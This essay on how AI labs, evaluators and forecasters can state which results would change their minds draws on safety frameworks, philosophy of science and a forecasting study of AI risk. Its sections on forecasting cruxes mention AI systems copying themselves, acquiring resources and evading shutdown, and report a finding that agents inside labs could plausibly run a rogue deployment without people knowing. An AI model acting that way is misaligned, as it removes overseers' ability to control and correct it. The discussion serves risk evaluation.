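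OpenAI has said it will revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the decision to models approaching its critical thresholds. The company has a good case for the revision, though the timing invites suspicion. The Hugging Face break-in provided new information about the dangers of training and testing models, and would have justified a rewrite whatever Astra had scored. OpenAI also reported Astra's result under the old wording before changing it. In November it published safeguards for research, internal use and outside release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). They include a mechanism to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, a limit that is far easier to check than the wording "sufficiently minimize".

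An earlier revision of OpenAI's framework, in 2025, made less information available by dropping the lowest two of the original four risk levels. These had never stopped a release, but *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argued that they had helped people judge how dangerous different models were. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, explaining in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with the risk through its rules for models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those measures may work, but no persuasion score can now delay a release under the framework.

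Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's position in the same month. Anthropic had concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The comparison proves little because the two companies had different models and different incidents. But it fits the expectation that a company can more easily argue its way around a requirement to make a strong argument than a requirement to halt.

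### What the law requires

Governments have begun to make these voluntary documents mandatory. According to Anthropic, measures such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act are starting to require the most advanced developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

The European code also covers risk acceptance, or deciding what level of risk is low enough to go ahead. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer based mainly on the code's safety chapter, covers risk acceptance after risk identification and analysis. If a company states its criterion for accepting risk before the tests, the criterion serves the same purpose as the head of product's signed page.

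Anthropic keeps its legal duties separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while other documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework, cover the more specific definitions in laws such as SB 53. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it changed a voluntary commitment, but not necessarily its duties under California law. Anyone checking whether a company has kept its commitments therefore needs to read both its voluntary policy and its legal compliance documents, and to keep copies of old versions.

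## Does failing to answer show bad faith?

OpenAI and Anthropic struggled to keep to their criteria, but they did set some. Other people can't name any result that would change their minds. Sometimes this is because they are protecting a belief, but a good scientist may also be unable to answer, for a reason philosophers have understood for more than a century.

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point behind Lakatos's example of the radio telescope, which is that physicists never test a theory on its own. If T is the theory, A is everything else an astronomer assumes, from the workings of the telescope to the list of known planets, and O is the observation they expect, then:

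(T and A) implies O

O does not happen

So T is false, or something in A is false

The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

Astronomers have used this freedom with mixed results. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was responsible. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury strayed too, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, close to the sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades and found nothing. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. If somebody had asked Le Verrier in 1846 which orbit would make him give up Newton's theory, he would have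 had no good answer, but he would still have been right to keep it.

Lakatos imagined an astronomer who sees a planet off course and proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. Nobody can find the second planet, so the astronomer proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no dust, so the astronomer suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. The astronomer never has to admit that the theory of gravity is wrong. Lakatos thought that scientists often behave like this and are often right to. They protect the "hard core" of a research programme by adjusting a "protective belt" of other assumptions around it.

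The astronomer can still say what would lower their confidence, even if no single observation would make them give up the theory. Suppose they are 95% sure of the theory, and that each proposed rescue has an even chance of working if the theory is true and no chance if it is false. After one failed rescue, the astronomer should be 90% sure, and after each of the next four failures, 83%, 70%, 54% and 37%. None of the five failures refutes the theory, but together they should leave the astronomer thinking it is probably false. The observatory's director can also set a limit without settling the scientific question, for example by refusing to pay for a fourth search.

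Lakatos also had a way to judge a rescue. He called a programme progressive if its adjustments led to new predictions that turned out to be right, as Le Verrier's did with Neptune, and degenerating if they only explained away existing results. The head of product's complaint that real networks have defenders could be either kind of adjustment. If the complaint is right, adding defenders to the hacking tasks should lower the score a lot, and a head of product who says so in advance has made a prediction that could turn out wrong. If the score then stays at 57, that rescue has failed, and they should be less sure that the model is safe.

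### When rivals agree on the predictions first

Scientists who disagree can try to settle these matters before the experiment through an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of opposing theories design a test together. The Cogitate Consortium ran one of the most ambitious, comparing two theories of consciousness, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another, and its supporters expect to find it mainly towards the back of the brain.

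Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions beforehand, and researchers who supported neither theory collected the data. They showed 256 people pictures such as faces and objects for different lengths of time and recorded their brain activity by three methods. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay in synchrony for as long as a picture was visible, but they didn't. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the picture vanished, but this was mostly absent. Some of each theory's other predictions were correct.

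Neither camp gave up its theory. In 2023, after the first results came out, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued, among other things, that the experiments had tested particular theorists' predictions, which did not really follow from the theory's central ideas, another example of Duhem's problem. The collaboration was still useful because both camps had said in advance that these results would count against them, so neither could present its failed prediction as a success.

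A related project, INTREPID, had the same difficulty at the design stage. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports one of its experiments, explains that an experiment may test one theory directly while supporters of the others have to add assumptions to get any prediction at all. They then have little confidence in that prediction. Searching for a test on which every theory has a prediction can also lead researchers to compromise by testing something peripheral to all of them. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking each person how closely a prediction follows from their main view, and which assumption they would blame first if it failed.

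Few people switch sides during an adversarial collaboration. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their views, 24% that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One team found that its own analytical choice had caused part of the conflict. Another scholar said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, since Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and heard from nobody who had started a collaboration and abandoned it.

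### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The study closest to the subject of AI evaluations took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The worried group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

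The researchers asked all participants how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Participants then spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking to a member of the other group on video calls, most of which had a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

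| Median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change was partly due to outside events. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring, soon after the release of GPT-4.

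The groups had listened to each other. When the researchers asked for the best arguments on each side, sceptics described the worried group's case much as its members did, and vice versa. Both groups were also willing to say what would change their minds. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The researchers turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four, which included longer versions of earlier ones. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

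#### How the cruxes were scored

Rosenberg and colleagues first measured how much each crux could be expected to change one person's belief. They called this the value of information, although it concerns only beliefs, whereas the board's figure of 4.6 for the hacking test measured how much the test would improve a decision. If C is the crux, *p* is the person's present probability of catastrophe and *q* is their probability once they know the answer, the score is:

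P(C) × D(*q* if yes, *p*) + P(not C) × D(*q* if no, *p*)

where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

D is zero if the answer doesn't change the belief, and grows as the belief changes more. The logarithms give weight to changes in small probabilities, so a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. The researchers then divided the score by the maximum possible, which is the score for learning with certainty whether the catastrophe will happen.

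In one example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. This crux scores only about 2% of the maximum, even though it sounds useful. On the same measure, the median worried participant's own best crux scored 5.3%, and the median sceptic's scored 9.5%.

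A second score measured how far a crux would bring two people together. The best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled setting. Two participants, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, were the middle pair on this crux:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap between them |
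|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into a probability of about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic scale, the crux was expected to remove about 5% of the disagreement.

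The table also shows where that 5% comes from. If evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now, because Yael's worry will rise a lot and Blake's hardly at all. Their views will get closer only if the years pass without such a finding and Yael becomes less worried.

#### Why honest people had so little to offer

The sceptics' low starting point explains part of this. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So a confident person who answers honestly has to name something they consider improbable. On the METR question, the median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Naming an unlikely finding is therefore not, by itself, evidence of evasion.

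The groups also looked at different things, with worried participants caring most about progress in making AI systems safe and sceptics about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Among events due by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median worried participant would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their forecast at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think tribalism is a less likely explanation than participants seeing such a change as a sign that persuasive new evidence had appeared. Under either explanation, the groups can't settle their disagreement by relying on each other's judgment if they don't trust it.

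Twenty-two people are a small sample, particularly when the organisers chose them because they disagreed, and many of the cruxes' rankings could be due to chance. The study also didn't cover how people would respond to several events at once. Even so, it provides good evidence that sincere people can spend weeks looking for a near-term test of their disagreement and find nothing that would change their views much.

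#### What has happened since

One of the 33 short questions asked whether AI would solve one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median worried participant 10%. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Going by the participants' earlier answers, the solution should barely have changed their minds about catastrophe. The median worried participant put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12% and 0.10% respectively.

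The news about the METR crux is harder to interpret. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most advanced internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. A worried participant might say that this nearly settles the question. A sceptic could reply that a "minimal" deployment that agents could "plausibly" start falls short of agents copying themselves, gathering resources and evading shutdown in the outside world. The wording of the crux allows both readings, since an AI system might evade shutdown by renting spare servers under several names or by breaking into a guarded data centre, which is far harder.

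Doing well on early questions doesn't give forecasters much authority on later ones either. An earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about many risks. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But across all the questions resolved so far, forecasters' accuracy was almost unrelated to how large they thought the long-term risks were. A sceptic who was wrong about the Olympiad should expect faster progress in future, but may still have honest reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely.

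### One result, two readings

Some participants agreed on what they would see but disagreed about what it would mean. One of the longer-term questions was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 said this would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Both groups were divided. Some participants reasoned that such growth would require very powerful AI, which is dangerous. Others reasoned that if AI systems had made everyone that much richer without killing anybody, people must have learned to control them.

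The worried group disagreed in a similar way about the METR crux. One participant would add ten percentage points to their forecast after a positive finding, because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Another would be a little less worried, because evaluators who were good enough to discover these abilities might also be able to prevent a disaster.

In such cases the result alone can't settle the argument, and the evaluator should ask for the reasoning behind each answer. The two readings of economic growth differ over whether people control the AI systems that produce it, so a more useful question might be whether operators can reliably stop a system in the middle of valuable work. On the hacking test, a score of 57 might worry the safety researcher, who expects attackers to use the model, but reassure a colleague who expects defenders to use it to find weaknesses first. The evaluator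 could then measure how quickly defenders with the model repair the flaws it finds. If repairs take months and attacks take hours, that would be evidence against the colleague's reading.

Questions about regulation caused further confusion. A participant might believe that a new safety law would reduce the danger, but that governments would pass it only after something alarming had happened. When asked how worried they would be if the law passed, they could honestly say more worried or less, depending on whether they considered the law alone or also the events that led to it. The evaluator should specify which to consider.

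People's answers can also change with more thought. One question asked participants to imagine two disasters caused by AI, the second worse than the first. The median worried participant put the chance of catastrophe after such events at 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, and at 17%, below where they had started, when they spent an hour. Perhaps they had realised that early disasters might frighten governments into acting. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%. Somebody who hesitates over a question like this may be giving it the attention it needs, and an evaluator who insists on an immediate answer may get one that the person would reject an hour later.

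### When the dispute is about values

Two people can also agree about all the facts but want different things. The board put the harm from releasing a dangerous model at 100 and the harm from delay at 10, so its limit for release was a 10% chance that the model was dangerous. A director who put the harm from releasing a dangerous model at 1,000 should release only if that chance is below 1%.

Both directors start at 20% and accept that a pass on the hacking test would lower that to 3%. At 3%, the first would release the model and the second would still delay. A flag would make both delay. So the second director has to say that no result of this test would change their decision, although they are as open to evidence as the first. They could add that they would release the model if it passed a test that misses no more than about 3% of dangerous models, instead of 10%. If no one can build that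 test, the directors need to argue about how bad the harm would be and who would suffer it.

Some of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study regarded their own low forecasts as alarming. One wrote that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. A sceptic with this view could support the same precautions as someone in the worried group without either of them changing their mind about the probability.

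Other objections don't depend on a probability. An adviser might oppose training a medical model on patients' records without their consent. If the company asks which accuracy score would change the adviser's mind, the adviser can honestly answer that none would, because the objection is about consent. The company could instead ask whether the adviser would still object if the company removed the names or let patients opt out. The answers would show which facts matter to the adviser and whether the company can meet the objection. People do revise their values, but usually after thinking about a hard case or hearing from someone the decision affects.

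### How askers misuse the question

The person asking can be biased too. The most common abuse of the question is probably to demand criteria from only one side. The head of product asks the safety researcher which result would prove the model safe enough to release, the researcher hesitates, and the head of product treats the hesitation as permission to release it. But wanting to release the model is also a position, and the head of product hasn't said what would make them abandon it. In the scheming dispute, the sceptic and the worried researcher both had to answer. A simple rule is that whoever asks the question should answer it first, in the same detail they expect from the other person.

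One side can also control the criteria without meaning to. One of the 2023 cruxes was whether someone would find a theoretical solution by 2030 to the problem of giving AI systems the right aims, as judged by experts the worried group chose. A positive verdict would have lowered the median worried participant's estimate from 25% to 2%, but it would not have moved the median sceptic, who had no reason to rely on the other side's judges. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that such questions are less likely to work as cruxes when they depend on people from one camp and lack clear objective criteria.

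Another abuse is to insist on a single decisive result when the evidence is likely to come from several. Suppose a sceptic gives some danger a 1% chance, and each of five independent discoveries would double the odds. Any one discovery would raise the sceptic's estimate to only about 2%, so they may truthfully say that no single one would change their mind. All five together would raise it to about 24%. The asker should find out how the person would respond to several results before calling them immovable.

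Treating hesitation as bad faith is worse, because the asker can then find bad faith in any answer. They can say that a person who names an unlikely result is playing safe, one who names a likely result has seen the data, and one who asks for time is hiding something. This is the same trap that Spee described in the witch courts. The asker should have to say beforehand which answer would persuade them that the other person is open-minded.

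Answering can also be risky. A junior engineer who names a damaging score in front of the head of product may be putting a promotion at risk, so silence is better evidence about the meeting than about the engineer's beliefs. Rosenberg and colleagues gave their participants false names in the published report and paid them for up to ten hours a week. An evaluator can at least keep a junior engineer's name out of the report.

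### Telling the reasons apart

Someone without a good answer may not have thought about the question, may have strong and honest reasons for expecting one result, or may be defending a conclusion they want. The evaluator can get some idea of which is true by helping the person look for an answer and seeing how they respond.

| What the evaluator does | Hasn't thought about it | Strong prior | Motivated reasoning |
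|---|---|---|---|
| Shows several invented results | Settles on a criterion | Names one quickly, but thinks it very unlikely | Finds a reason to dismiss every unwelcome result |
| Asks for probabilities | Gives rough figures that become consistent with help | Gives small changes that average out to their present belief | Becomes surer after a good result but no less sure after a bad one |
| Repairs the fault they complained about | Accepts the new test | Accepts it and still expects the same result | Discovers another fault |
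| Asks what else would follow if they were wrong | Needs time to work it out | Can describe that world in some detail | Changes the subject, or says it can't happen |

None of these signs is reliable. They are inferred from experiments on other people and other topics, and nobody has established how often they would mislead an evaluator. The first and third signs are the weakest when seen only once, because a bad test may really have several faults, and an expert may notice one only after someone fixes another. Doubting a surprising result more than an expected one isn't in itself a sign of bias, as the earlier calculation about a possibly faulty test showed.

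The second sign is more useful because the evaluator can check it with arithmetic. But inconsistent numbers often come from people who aren't used to probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 incoherent forecasts, about 2% of the total, from a group that included some of the best forecasters in the world. If the person corrects the numbers once they see the problem, the evaluator has no reason to suspect bad faith.

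Being able to explain the other side's case can show that someone knows the arguments, but it is a poor guide to good faith. Both groups in the 2023 study could do this, yet they hardly changed their views. People are also unreliable judges of what will influence them. Lilley and Wheaton's respondents expected facts to change their views more than they did. In the 2023 study, worried participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but some then lowered their forecasts considerably because politicians had begun to pay attention. A mismatch between what someone says would change their mind and what actually does is therefore weak evidence of bias in either direction.

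Repeated failure to answer is much stronger evidence than a first failure that a sponsor has already settled on a conclusion. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 sponsors have settled and the other 80 are open to persuasion. The first time an evaluator asks, 18 of the settled sponsors have no answer. Another 40 of the open ones have none either, because few people think about such things in advance. A sponsor without an answer then has an 18 in 58 chance of being settled, or about 31%, which is not much higher than the original 20%. The evaluator then explains the question to these 58 sponsors, shows them mock results and gives them a week. If 15 of the 18 settled sponsors and 5 of the 40 open ones still have no answer, the chance that a sponsor without an answer is settled rises to 15 in 20, or 75%.

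These figures are invented, and a real evaluator won't know the proportions. But even in this favourable example, an evaluator who accused every sponsor who failed twice would be wrong about one in four of them. It is safer to record what the evaluator observed: "We asked twice, with examples, and the sponsor did not identify a result that would delay the release." The sponsor can correct that statement by naming such a result.
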